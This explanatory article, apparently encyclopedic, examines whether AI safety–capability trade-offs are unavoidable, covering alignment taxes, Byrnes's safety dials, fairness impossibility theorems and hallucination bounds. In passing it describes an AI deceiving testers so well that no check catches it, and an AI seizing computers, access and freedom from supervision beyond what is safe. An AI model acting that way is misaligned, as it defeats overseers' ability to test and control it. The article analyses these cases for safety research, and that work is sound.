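# Whether trade-offs are unavoidable for capable AI, and what that means for finding a perfect objective

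## What a trade-off is and what a perfect objective would have to do

A trade-off exists when no available option is best for every aim, so getting more of one means getting less of another. Trade-offs are a central topic in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, because of two ideas that seem to conflict. Some researchers argue that any AI capable enough to be useful must involve trade-offs, above all between how safe it is and how much it can do. Others hope to find a single value that an AI could maximise with nothing lost. Whether the first idea rules out the second depends a good deal on what "maximise" and "lost" mean.

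An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a firm, or a program that steers a car. Its feasible options are the ones it can carry out. An objective is the score that the agent tries to make as high as possible. Decision theorists call this score a utility function. Machine learning researchers call it a reward function, especially in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A perfect objective would be a single score that is highest, among possible outcomes, for the one that is best by the values that matter. Because only possible outcomes count, an objective can be perfect even if the best of them falls short of what anyone would wish for.

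Most real decisions involve several aims. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the operator of a dam, who can store water through the winter and spring to irrigate fields later, but a fuller lake raises the risk of a flood. The operator must also consider hydropower and navigation. The guide also cites work that lists some seventeen objectives for the purchase of a single military tank. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the example of autonomous cars, whose designers must balance fuel costs, efficiency and safety.

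### Four plans

Suppose a hospital can bring in an AI system under one of four plans, and its staff score each plan from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for safety. The last three columns of the table give each plan's total score under different weights for the two aims.

| Plan | Usefulness | Safety | Equal weights | 3:1 for usefulness | 3:1 for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 | 29 | 15 |
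| B | 7 | 6 | 13 | 27 | 25 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

B is both more useful and safer than D, so nobody who cares about those two aims has a reason to pick D. In optimisation terms, B dominates D, meaning that it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates, here A, B and C. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who developed the idea in 1896, though *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications* (Miettinen, 1994) traces the definition to Francis Edgeworth in 1881.

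Dominance rules out D but cannot rank the remaining plans, because in any pair of them one is more useful and the other is safer. Hayes and colleagues explain that several aims give only a partial ordering of the options, and that choosing the best one requires further information about priorities. Scalarisation supplies that information by combining the separate scores into one number, so that any two options can be compared. The simplest method is a weighted sum, in which each weight sets how much one unit of an aim adds to the total. B scores highest with equal weights, A with weights of 3:1 in favour of usefulness, and C with weights of 3:1 in favour of safety. D never scores highest as long as both weights are positive.

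Every set of weights implies an exchange rate, which is the most of one aim that the decision maker would give up for one more unit of another. Under equal weights, a point of safety is worth one point of usefulness. If usefulness is weighted 3:1, a point of safety is worth a third of a point, and if safety is weighted 3:1, it is worth three. The plans also have exchange rates. Moving from A to B loses 2 points of usefulness and gains 4 of safety, or half a point lost for each point gained. Moving from B to C loses 4 and gains 3, or one and a third points lost for each point gained. Miettinen distinguishes the rates built into the options, which are facts that the decision maker cannot affect, from the "marginal rate of substitution", which is the rate that the decision maker would accept. The best plan is the one from which every further swap would lose more than it gains under the chosen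 weights. Under equal weights, the move from A to B is worth making and the move from B to C is not, so the hospital should choose B. B is also the best choice under any other weights that make a point of safety worth between half a point and one and a third points of usefulness.

The result of using equal weights depends on the scale of each score, so equal weights are not a neutral setting. If the staff had scored safety out of 100, giving the plans 20, 60, 90 and 50, the same equal weights would have put C first. Scalarisation also doesn't have to use a weighted sum. The staff could instead multiply each plan's two original scores, which gives 18, 42, 27 and 25 and again favours B. With multiplication, the exchange rate between safety and usefulness depends on a plan's scores. At A, where safety is low, a small gain in safety is worth a gain in usefulness about four and a half times as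 large. At C, it is worth a gain in usefulness only a third as large.

### Loss in a part and loss overall

Taken separately, the best available scores are 9 for usefulness and 9 for safety. Miettinen calls this combination the ideal point and observes that it would be the solution if it were feasible, but in general it is not, because the aims conflict. Every plan falls short of the ideal point on at least one aim. B has 2 points less usefulness than A and 3 points less safety than C. A has 7 points less safety than C, and C has 6 points less usefulness than A. Each shortfall is a loss in a part, which means getting less of one aim than some other available option would have given. Every trade-off involves loss in a part by definition.

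Loss overall, by contrast, means getting an outcome that is worse, all aims considered, than the best available one. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth measures this kind of loss as u(b) − u(r), where u is the true value of an outcome, b is the best feasible outcome and r is the outcome that results from maximising some stand-in for u. If the hospital's aims really do deserve equal weight, then choosing plan B loses nothing overall, while C loses 1 point, A loses 2 and D loses 3.

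Much of the dispute about perfect objectives depends on which of these losses people mean by "without loss". Those who argue that useful AI cannot avoid trade-offs are claiming that there will be losses in a part, while those who hope for a perfect objective need to claim only that the overall loss can be zero. Both claims can be true of the same four plans. If "without loss" meant no loss in any part, only a plan scoring 9 and 9 would qualify, and no choice of objective could produce one, because an objective only ranks the available options.

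If a score goes up whenever any aim improves and no other aim gets worse, then its maximum lies on the Pareto frontier. Miettinen proves this by contradiction, since any option that dominated the maximum would have a higher score. A maximiser of such a score will therefore never choose a plan like D. The proof assumes that more is always better, and Miettinen relays an exception in which people generally like to see more deer in a forest until the herd is large enough to strip the undergrowth.

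But choosing B loses nothing only if the weights used to score it are the right ones. For someone who is right to weight usefulness three times as heavily as safety, B scores 2 points less than A. For someone who is right to weight safety three times as heavily as usefulness, it scores 5 points less than C. A perfect objective would therefore need the right score, which has to meet several requirements at once.

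### Three requirements

First, there has to be a correct way to weigh the aims against each other, and a single number has to be able to express it. Neth assumes this for the sake of argument, positing a true utility function that "encodes how to make tradeoffs", and studies problems that arise even so. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who proposed in 2021 that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence, also held that a single reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that weighted sums can miss some options on the frontier and that no single number can represent some rankings. An older doubt from philosophy is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure could settle every conflict between them.

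Even if a score exists, it is useful only if people can state it or a system can learn it. Miettinen thinks it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, for decision makers to write down the function behind their own preferences, and adds that those who manage it may come to doubt the result. Vamplew and colleagues point out that we can interpret a squirrel's behaviour as maximising a single quantity, "survival", without having any idea how to build a reward signal that would make another agent behave like a squirrel.

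Hayes and colleagues describe a semi-blind process in which engineers assign rewards and penalties to events, train the system, look at what it does, and adjust the scores until the behaviour is acceptable. The engineers try only a few of the possible scores, so an acceptable result may be far from the best one, and it is hard to foresee what a change in the weights will do. With the hospital's plans, for example, the staff could start from equal weights, raise the weight on usefulness from 1 to 1.9, and see no change. Just past 2, the choice switches from B to A and safety drops from 6 to 2.

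Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* gives a reason to expect that the score will be hard to state. The philosopher William Frankena listed things people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a just distribution of goods, and they do not appear to reduce to one another. Freedom, for example, does not seem to matter only because it makes people happy. An agent with a little influence might raise happiness by giving people more freedom, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness would look for more direct means, such as, in Yudkowsky's example, a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. If the items on the list are separate, no short formula will capture them all. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can establish this definitively without first settling what makes a value correct.

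This is an argument against writing objectives by hand, and Yudkowsky himself concludes that AI systems will have to learn values instead. Learning may be more promising, but it does not avoid the problem because, as Neth points out, learning an agent's preferences is equivalent, under suitable assumptions, to learning its utility function. Coherent preferences are not enough either, since they guarantee only that the AI maximises some utility function, which could be a terrible one.

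Even if the right score exists and people get close to it, a system still has to be able to pursue it at full strength despite the remaining errors. Yudkowsky doubts this as well. In his thought experiment, an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, because the missing part could be the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the good life. Errors do not always do this much damage. If equal weights are correct for the hospital, its staff can overrate usefulness by almost a factor of two and still choose B, and if they overrate it somewhat more, they lose 2 points out of 13. It is still an open question whether a powerful AI with a vast range of options would be in the hospital's position or in the one Yudkowsky fears.

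Neth describes a dilemma between having an objective that people can state and having one that is safe to maximise. An objective that covers everything that matters is too complicated to write down, so people would have to write down a narrower proxy for it. Under plausible conditions, maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse. Neth grants that a true objective exists, so the dilemma would remain even if philosophers resolved every doubt about how to weigh values.

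### Three things that go by the name

The word "trade-off" also has more than one meaning. Often it refers to limited resources. In the model Neth discusses, an outcome is feasible only if the resources it requires stay within a fixed budget. In one example, the goods are happiness x and beauty y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Putting all the resources into either good would bring it to about 4.25. If the sum of the two is what counts, the best division gives about 3.32 of each. Each good is then below its own maximum, but the sum is as high as the budget allows. This kind of scarcity doesn't threaten a perfect objective, since the job of an objective is to weigh scarce goods. Scarcity can also ease. If someone devised a plan for the hospital scoring 8 and 7, it would dominate B, and the old compromise would no longer be worth making.

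Conflicts among values are different, because better information does not necessarily resolve them. Two doctors might accept every figure in the hospital's table and still disagree, one favouring B and the other C, because they differ on how much of one outcome to give up for another. Vamplew and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about many ethical questions and that basic values differ between individuals and cultures. Their example is a self-driving car, which has to weigh travel time and energy against harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. Its engineers are unlikely to be experts in ethics or law and may not bear responsibility for what the car does, so it is odd to let them set the weights. Such conflicts raise doubt about whether a right score exists.

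Finally, some trade-offs are design choices between safety and capability. Researchers speak of a safety-capability dial, which makes a system safer but less capable when turned one way, and the reverse when turned the other. Plans A and B might use the same AI system, with a doctor approving each recommendation under B and nobody doing so under A. The doctor's time is a scarce resource, so the kinds of trade-off can overlap. But even if the hospital had all the doctors it wanted, and everyone agreed on how much safety is worth, a system that waits for approval might still be unable to do everything an unsupervised one can.

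## The argument that every safe design gives up some capability

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that every plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, will contain at least one safety-capability dial. Requiring a doctor to approve each recommendation at the hospital is one such dial. Byrnes thinks dials are bad because he expects some people to choose the less safe setting, whether from ambition, competitiveness, or desperation to save a dying child or a failing company. He doubts that liability insurance would stop them, because insurers cannot price an unprecedented catastrophe and the worst catastrophes would leave nobody to sue. But if every plan has a dial, having one is no reason to reject a plan. Researchers should ask how bad the dial is and how to limit the harm.

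### Four dials

Byrnes gives four examples. A developer that uses people, money and computing power to test a system before release cannot also use them to build the next, more powerful one. Keeping humans in the loop slows an AI down and stops it from carrying out plans that humans cannot understand. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, also expects human involvement to become very difficult and expensive. Access to the internet, money and extra computers lets an AI do more, but also makes a failure harder to contain. Finally, an AI that follows laws and social norms conservatively will pass up some actions that would have been very good.

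An obvious reply is that testing also helps capability, since developers who find out what is wrong with a system can improve it. Byrnes agrees, but only up to a point. Some amount of testing is best for capability, and any testing beyond it costs capability while still adding some safety. Suppose the firm that supplies the hospital has a fixed staff and a fixed deadline, and would get these results from different amounts of testing:

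| Weeks of testing | Capability score | Chance of a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20% |
| 2 | 75 | 12% |
| 4 | 80 | 8% |
| 6 | 77 | 6% |
| 8 | 70 | 5% |

Capability and safety both improve for the first four weeks, so there is no trade-off. The next two weeks lower capability by 3 points and risk by 2 percentage points, and the two after that lower capability by 7 points and risk by only 1 percentage point. A firm that cared only about capability would stop at four weeks and accept an 8% chance of failure. Byrnes's argument can therefore hold even if safety and capability rise together over a long stretch, as long as capability peaks while further checks would still make the system safer.

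### Whether the examples prove the rule

Adam Shimi, who has studied how alignment researchers support their claims, objected that a list of examples is a bad way to show that something is unavoidable, because the examples may be unrepresentative. He still found a better argument implicit in the list, that any proposal could have a dial in any of these places and must have one in at least one of them. Byrnes didn't give a reason for the second claim.

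To supply that reason, Shimi borrowed a method from theoretical computer science, where researchers trying to prove that something is impossible try to build a counterexample and study why it fails. A counterexample to Byrnes's claim would be a design for which everyone agrees that no further safety measures are worth taking. Shimi could think of two ways this might happen. Further checks might be useless, for instance because the AI deceives people so well that no test or supervisor would catch it. Or everyone, including the most worried researchers, might be certain that the scheme works. In the first case, he argued, the worried researchers would say not to build or release the system at all, which is a larger trade-off. He found the second case wildly improbable.

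These two cases are not exhaustive. In the table, the dial would disappear if the risk stopped falling after week four, either because the tests could not detect the remaining failures or because there were none left. Shimi's cases roughly match these possibilities, although a system could be free of failures without anyone being certain of it. The dial would also disappear if further checks stopped lowering the capability score. This is hard to arrange with testing, because staff and computers nearly always have other uses. It is easier with laws and norms, because an AI whose most effective plan is already lawful loses nothing by obeying the law.

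Agreement is also weak evidence that there is no trade-off. Everyone at the firm might think the fifth and sixth weeks of testing are worthwhile and the seventh and eighth are not. They would agree, but they would still be giving up 3 points of capability for safety.

A weaker version of Byrnes's conclusion holds despite these gaps. He needs only one dial per proposal, and testing will usually be one, because developers have limited resources and are never quite sure that a system is safe. The argument does not establish that all four dials are always present, or that any of them requires giving up much capability.

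Shimi saw no hope of a formal proof in the near future, because nobody could define the relevant terms precisely enough. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed a much narrower question, proving that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict under explicitly stated conditions.

### The best safe plan and the best plan

David Johnston claims more generally that, for almost any goal and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves more of it unsafely. He thinks this is probably true under fairly weak assumptions, and that someone could define its terms precisely enough to prove it, but he does not offer a proof.

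The core of the claim is a fact about maximums. Let P be the set of all the plans that an AI could carry out, let S be the safe plans in that set, and let f(p) be how much of the goal a plan p achieves. Then:

max f(p) for p in S ≤ max f(p) for p in P

The best safe plan is one of the plans in P, so it cannot be better than the best plan in P. The two are equally good when at least one of the best plans in P is safe.

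If each of the four hospital plans from section 1 must score at least 5 for safety to count as safe, the most useful safe plan is B, which is 2 points less useful than A. If the standard were only 2, A would count as safe and the hospital would lose no usefulness. If it were 7, only C would qualify, and C scores 3 for usefulness. Raising the standard can reduce the usefulness of the best safe plan or leave it unchanged, but can never increase it.

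Johnston needs the inequality to be strict, which requires the further premise that every plan that achieves the maximum is unsafe. This is often plausible for open-ended goals. An AI that tries to earn as much money as possible can nearly always use more computers, access and freedom from supervision, so its best plan is likely to take more of them than is safe.

The premise is less plausible for goals that an AI can complete. An AI that schedules a hospital's operating rooms can produce a timetable with no clashes, and an unsafe plan couldn't improve on that. Johnston's defenders could reply that an unsafe plan might raise the chance of success, say from 99.9% to 99.99%, by seizing some spare computers as a backup. The inequality would then be strict, but the safe plan would fall short by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So "almost any goal" is believable if even the smallest loss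 counts, but much less believable if the loss has to be large enough to matter.

A safety restriction makes an agent do worse by its own goal only when that goal leaves safety out or gives it less weight than the restriction does. With equal weights on usefulness and safety, B was already the hospital's best plan, so the hospital loses nothing under a rule that excludes A.

The inequality compares the best plans in each set, but real systems cannot search every plan, and a restriction can help them find a good one. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) gives the example of language models. A raw model, which has only learned to continue text, can write almost anything but is of little use for most paid work. Further training greatly narrows what it writes but makes a much larger share of it useful.

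A safety rule can make an AI more likely to find an excellent plan, even if the rule excludes the very best one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 plans are excellent and an AI has time to examine 50 at random. It has about a 40% chance of finding an excellent one. If a safety rule cuts the list to 100 plans and keeps 8 of the excellent ones, the chance rises above 99%. Some proposed designs deliberately avoid maximizing. Quantilizers, for example, choose at random from among the better ordinary plans.

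The inequality also assumes that the AI has the same plans available with and without the restriction. A hospital may trust a restricted system enough to connect it to patient records and let it order drugs, while a less trustworthy system stays on one doctor's laptop. The safer system then has more options, and its best plan may be better than anything the other system can do. It would still do at least as well by its goal if it could keep that access without the restriction, so a developer might be tempted to loosen the restriction once the hospital trusts the system.

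### The alignment tax

Researchers call the cost of safety an alignment tax. The entry *Alignment Tax* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned alternative. That cost can be money, developers' time, computing power or lost performance. The earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky.

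On Byrnes's scale, the tax is 0% if there is no trade-off between safety and capability, and infinite if people know how to build unsafe AGI but not safe AGI. A tax of 50% would mean that a safe system costs 1.5 times as much as an unsafe one.

Byrnes would reject a safety proposal only if the answers to two questions are both yes. The first is whether an unsafe AI could devise and carry out plans that a safe one could not, even if the safe one had extra time, money and computing power. The second is whether the safe AI would be too limited to do superhuman research on AI safety. A safe AI that could do such research might help people build a more capable safe system, so its limits need not be permanent.

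The second test matters more. Many restrictions permanently rule out some effective plan, and no amount of money will make that plan permissible, so many reasonable proposals would fail the first test. The second test is whether the remaining plans are good enough for a particular job.

If a proposal passes, Byrnes advises making its tax as low as possible. How low it has to be depends on the setting. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, suggests that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch to a cheaper rival. But if AI systems are doing safety research that would cost 1% of the budget for the next model before tax, a 1,000% tax raises that share only to 11%. Leike concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable in that case.

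Koen Holtman, commenting on Byrnes's argument, agreed that dials are inevitable but disputed that, for the alignment tax, "the lower the better". They disagree partly about which of two strategies to emphasise. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, reports Christiano's distinction between reducing the tax and finding ways to get people to pay it. Holtman focused on the second, arguing that governments that want to stop a race between selfish developers need dials they can force developers to use, which requires being able to detect cheating. On this view, a dial that inspectors can check may protect society better than one that has a lower tax but can't be checked. Holtman also thought that the word "tax" makes safety rules sound like a burden on business, whereas "enforcement" does not.

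Byrnes accepted the point about inspection and added it to his argument, but he maintained that the amount of capability given up still matters. However good the enforcement, more people will comply with a 0.1% tax than with an 80% tax, and someone could always do AGI research in a hidden basement or a secret military base. Holtman agreed that heavy enforcement drives people to escape it, and noted that the level of enforcement is itself a dial. By the end, their positions were close. If two dials are equally protective and equally easy to inspect, the one that gives up less capability is better, but that may not hold if one is easier to inspect than the other.

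Enforcement can also favour the wrong safety measures. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in 2026, Buck Shlegeris points out that a developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will choose the measures that satisfy those people. The measures that are easiest for an inspector to verify may not be the ones that remove the most risk for what the developer gives up.

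### Safety as a part of capability

One objection to the argument is that safety, properly defined, is part of capability, since an AI that corrupts a hospital's records is running the hospital badly. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that some safety techniques make systems more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. The technique made models less toxic and much more useful, and companies adopted it for commercial reasons.

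Whether such a tax is negative depends on the comparison. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so the tax is negative whenever the score rises. Byrnes compares a safe system with the unsafe one that people could build using the same training techniques. In a reply to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, one reader observed that developers could tell the raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, and doubted that this would reduce capability. Dropping a requirement cannot lower the best achievable helpfulness score, so under Byrnes's comparison the tax on that score is never negative.

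*The case for a negative alignment tax* concedes that some decisions will still involve trading small gains in performance against small gains in alignment. But it claims that a good technique can move the whole trade-off curve, as section 1's imagined plan scoring 8 and 7 would for the hospital. Even with that plan available, A would still be more useful and C safer.

Researchers also differ in what they measure. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research tries to improve average performance, while safety research has to limit how bad the worst outcomes can be. Suppose one system completes 99.9% of its tasks and does serious damage in the rest, while another completes 98% and stops to ask for help with the others. The first does better on an ordinary benchmark. A definition of capability that counts damage could favour the second, but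 anyone using it would have to decide how many completed tasks make up for one disaster, and so set an exchange rate between usefulness and safety. Defining capability this way is sensible, and choosing the safer system may then involve no overall loss, but that system still completes fewer tasks.

### Costs to the project and costs to the agent

Another objection is that some of the trade-offs Byrnes describes affect the project that builds an AI but leave the finished AI as capable as before. Leike divides the alignment tax into a performance tax, which makes the system worse at some task; a development tax, which is the money and effort spent on aligning it; and a time-to-deployment tax, which is the delay before release. Byrnes's testing example involves the last two, and an AI that has passed a year of tests may be just as capable as one that skipped them. His other three examples do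 limit what the AI can do once it is running.

These costs can be hard to tell apart. Leike proposes measuring a performance tax by the extra computing power needed to make up the lost performance. If a safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match a less safe model, the tax is 100%, but users need not notice any loss of quality if someone pays for the extra computing.

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. It rates schemes that train the most advanced AI systems to have human values as very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but not competitive on date, because they would probably take longer to get working. If that is right, giving an AI good values might delay its release but reduce its capability very little.

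This objection is strong against the slogan that safe AI is less capable AI, because testing is the best supported of the four dials and limits the agent least. It is less effective against Byrnes's practical argument. He worries that developers will be tempted to skip the tests, because one who spends a year on testing will have a weaker system at any given date than an equally skilled rival who does not.

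### Thresholds

The image of a dial suggests that each small turn makes a system a little safer and a little less capable. A reader replying to Johnston suggested instead that nearly all agents are safe below some level of capability, and that a growing share are dangerous as capability rises above it. If so, turning the dial has a large effect on safety near that level but little effect far below it.

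The most important question would then be whether an AI can do the job people need before it becomes dangerous. If the job requires a capability score of 70 and danger begins at 85, developers can stop at 75 and lose nothing they need. If danger begins at 60, no capability level is both safe and high enough for the job, even if the alignment tax is low up to that point. Byrnes's second test, whether a safe AI could at least do safety research, has the same structure.

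The abilities that make an AI useful may also differ from those that make it dangerous. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* points out that an AI able to plan billions of years ahead would be worth no more to today's customers than one with a far shorter horizon. Many stories of disaster depend on very long plans, so limiting the horizon could remove a good deal of danger with almost no loss of usefulness. This is consistent with the inequality between the best safe plan and the best plan, but it makes the inequality a poor guide to how much capability a safe design gives up. The location of the thresholds is an empirical question that neither Byrnes's examples nor Johnston's claim can settle.

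### Generality, agency and alignment

A stronger conjecture is that an AI can fully excel at only two of generality, agency and alignment, and must compromise on the third. Generality means competence across many fields, and agency means choosing and pursuing goals independently. A system that answers questions on any subject but takes no action gives up agency. A self-driving car gives up generality, because it acts without waiting for instructions but only on the road. An agent that pursues open-ended goals in every field would be hard to align unless people placed strict limits on it.

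If "fully excel" means reaching the highest possible level of all three, the conjecture just means that no design reaches the ideal point. That may well be true, but a system could fall slightly short on each and still be excellent. If the conjecture means that no system can be general, agentic and aligned enough to trust, it is a much more important claim and needs much better support.

The support for the trilemma consists mostly of sorting existing systems into pairs, which shows what people have built but leaves open what they could build. It has the same weakness that Shimi found in Byrnes's list, and it lacks the marginal step that makes the testing example convincing. Even the trilemma's proponent allows that new alignment methods might overcome it. One of the pairs also describes language models as assistants largely confined to a text box, but companies now run them as coding agents.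 Designers are therefore no longer giving up agency as recommended, and only evidence about how those agents behave can show how much alignment they have lost.

### From designs to objectives

Byrnes, Johnston and the trilemma all compare systems that people might build. A developer chooses how much testing, supervision or access each system will have. An objective instead ranks outcomes, and it can do so even when there is a trade-off.

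Suppose the hospital's supplier decides that avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth 2 points of capability. Subtracting twice the risk from the capability score gives 20, 51, 64, 65 and 60 for the five amounts of testing, so the firm should test for six weeks. The firm faces a trade-off between capability and risk, but it can still use a single objective to choose how much to test. Shlegeris makes the same point about what he calls a reasonable developer, who shares the values and beliefs of the people worried about safety but is in a hurry. He says that however one defines safety and usefulness, one can write a utility function over the two that describes the developer's choices.

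Some of the dials exist largely because people doubt the AI's objective or its competence. In Shimi's case of complete certainty, the AI has a perfect objective and makes no mistakes, and everyone knows this. Its developers would then have no reason to test it further, a doctor's approval would only delay treatment, and withholding computers from it would be a waste. It would follow laws and norms whenever that was best, since its objective would already count the harm of breaking them. Shimi is probably right that nobody will be in that position soon, but a perfect objective could exist even if nobody could confirm that an AI had it.

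Concluding from unavoidable dials that there is no perfect objective would require another premise, such as that no single score can correctly weigh safety against capability. Byrnes does not argue for such a premise, and his claim about designs does not depend on one.

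## Trade-offs that have been proved mathematically

Byrnes and Johnston argued that useful AI involves trade-offs, but neither offered a proof. In narrower settings, researchers have proved that certain desirable properties cannot all hold at once. The best-known example is Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings, and similar theorems cover population ethics and proxies. Other proofs concern risk scores, language models and systems that check computer programs. Each proof depends on exact definitions, so it matters whether the defined properties are the ones people want.

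### Fairness in risk scores

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to have some property, such as a disease or a future arrest. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions that a fair score might have to meet for two groups. Calibration requires scores to be accurate within each group, so that 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 have the property. Balance for the positive class requires people who have the property to get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who lack it. The paper proves that no score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same fraction of each group has the property.

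Suppose the hospital uses an AI system to estimate which patients have a disease. There are 100 patients in each of two groups. Every patient scores either 0.8 or 0.2, and the hospital treats those who score 0.8.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scoring 0.8 | 50 (40 sick, 10 healthy) | 20 (16 sick, 4 healthy) |
| Patients scoring 0.2 | 50 (10 sick, 40 healthy) | 80 (16 sick, 64 healthy) |
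| False positive rate (healthy but treated) | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 68, or 5.9% |
| False negative rate (sick but untreated) | 10 of 50, or 20% | 16 of 32, or 50% |
| Average score of sick patients | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score of healthy patients | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The scores are accurate in both groups, yet both have reason to complain. Healthy patients in group 1 are more than three times as likely as those in group 2 to get treatment they don't need, and sick patients in group 2 are two and a half times as likely as those in group 1 to go without treatment. A similar conflict arose in practice over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The journalist Julia Angwin and her colleagues accused it of bias against Black defendants, citing its unequal errors. Its defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants.

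To prove this, let x be the average score of healthy patients and y the average score of sick ones. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of sick people in it. So 50x + 50y = 50 in group 1, and 68x + 32y = 32 in group 2. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so both equations must hold. The first gives y = 1 − x, and substituting that into the second gives 36x = 0. So x is 0 and y is 1, which means every healthy patient scores 0 and every sick patient scores 1.

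If the groups had equal base rates, the two equations would be equivalent, and many values of x and y would satisfy both. For instance, if group 2 also had 50 sick patients and 50 high scores, its column in the table would match group 1's. Equal base rates make a fair score possible but do not guarantee one, because a system could still sort one group's patients better than the other's. The hospital could always meet all three conditions by giving everyone a score of 0.5, but doctors could not use that score to tell who was sick.

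A more capable system can reduce the conflict even if its predictions are imperfect. If the system could sort patients into scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the two groups' false positive rates would be 5% and 2.2%, and their false negative rates 5% and 10.9%. The gap in false positives would fall from 14 percentage points to 3, and the gap in false negatives from 30 to 6. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

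Extra computing power may not help, because the theorem assumes that the system's risk estimates are already exact for every combination of recorded facts. If two patients have identical records and only one is sick, telling them apart requires new information, such as another test result. For predictions of future arrests, that information may not exist yet.

The theorem also does not determine which condition to give up. The hospital could lower group 2's false negative rate to 20% by treating 48 of its 80 low-scoring patients at random. This would treat about 10 more sick patients but also about 38 more healthy ones, raising the false positive rate to 62%. The theorem limits the options, but an objective could still rank them by weighing missed cases, needless treatments and inequality between the groups.

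### False statements and calibration

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that language models produce. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to match the patterns in a very large collection of text. If it succeeds, it is calibrated, which here roughly means that it produces each piece of information as often as it occurs in real text. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that such a model will hallucinate about certain kinds of facts, even if its training text contains no errors.

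The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model cannot work out from a general rule. Suppose the training text contains 10,000 true reports of lunches, and 2,000 of them describe a lunch that appears nowhere else. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate how much of any new text will concern facts not seen at all. Here the estimate is 20%. A model that matches real text must therefore devote about 20% of its lunch reports to lunches it has never read about. It cannot tell which of these took place, and there are far more false reports it could make than true ones, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. In general:

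hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − two small terms

One of the small terms shrinks as possible falsehoods outnumber facts, and the other shrinks as the training set grows. The proof also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. If many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and make fewer mistakes. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in its training text, such as the titles of well-known articles, or about facts that follow rules, such as sums.

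A later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to errors in general. It turns a language model into a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid and false. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of possible false ones. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model produces it with probability above 1/E, and its test is an even mix of valid statements from the training distribution and false ones chosen at random. Then:

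error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces statements above the 1/E threshold and how often real text contains them.

The bound holds because either kind of misclassification implies errors in what the model writes. When the classifier labels a falsehood valid, the model produces that falsehood with probability above 1/E. When the classifier labels a valid statement false, the model produces that statement too rarely. If δ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold. There are too few valid statements to take much of it, so most of it goes to falsehoods.

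The paper's main example is birthdays. If a fifth of the training examples give a birthday that appears only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the exact bound is about 19%.

A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in the sense used here, because real text is not mostly people saying they don't know. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no further training. Losing this kind of calibration may matter very little to users, who usually want correct answers more than typical text.

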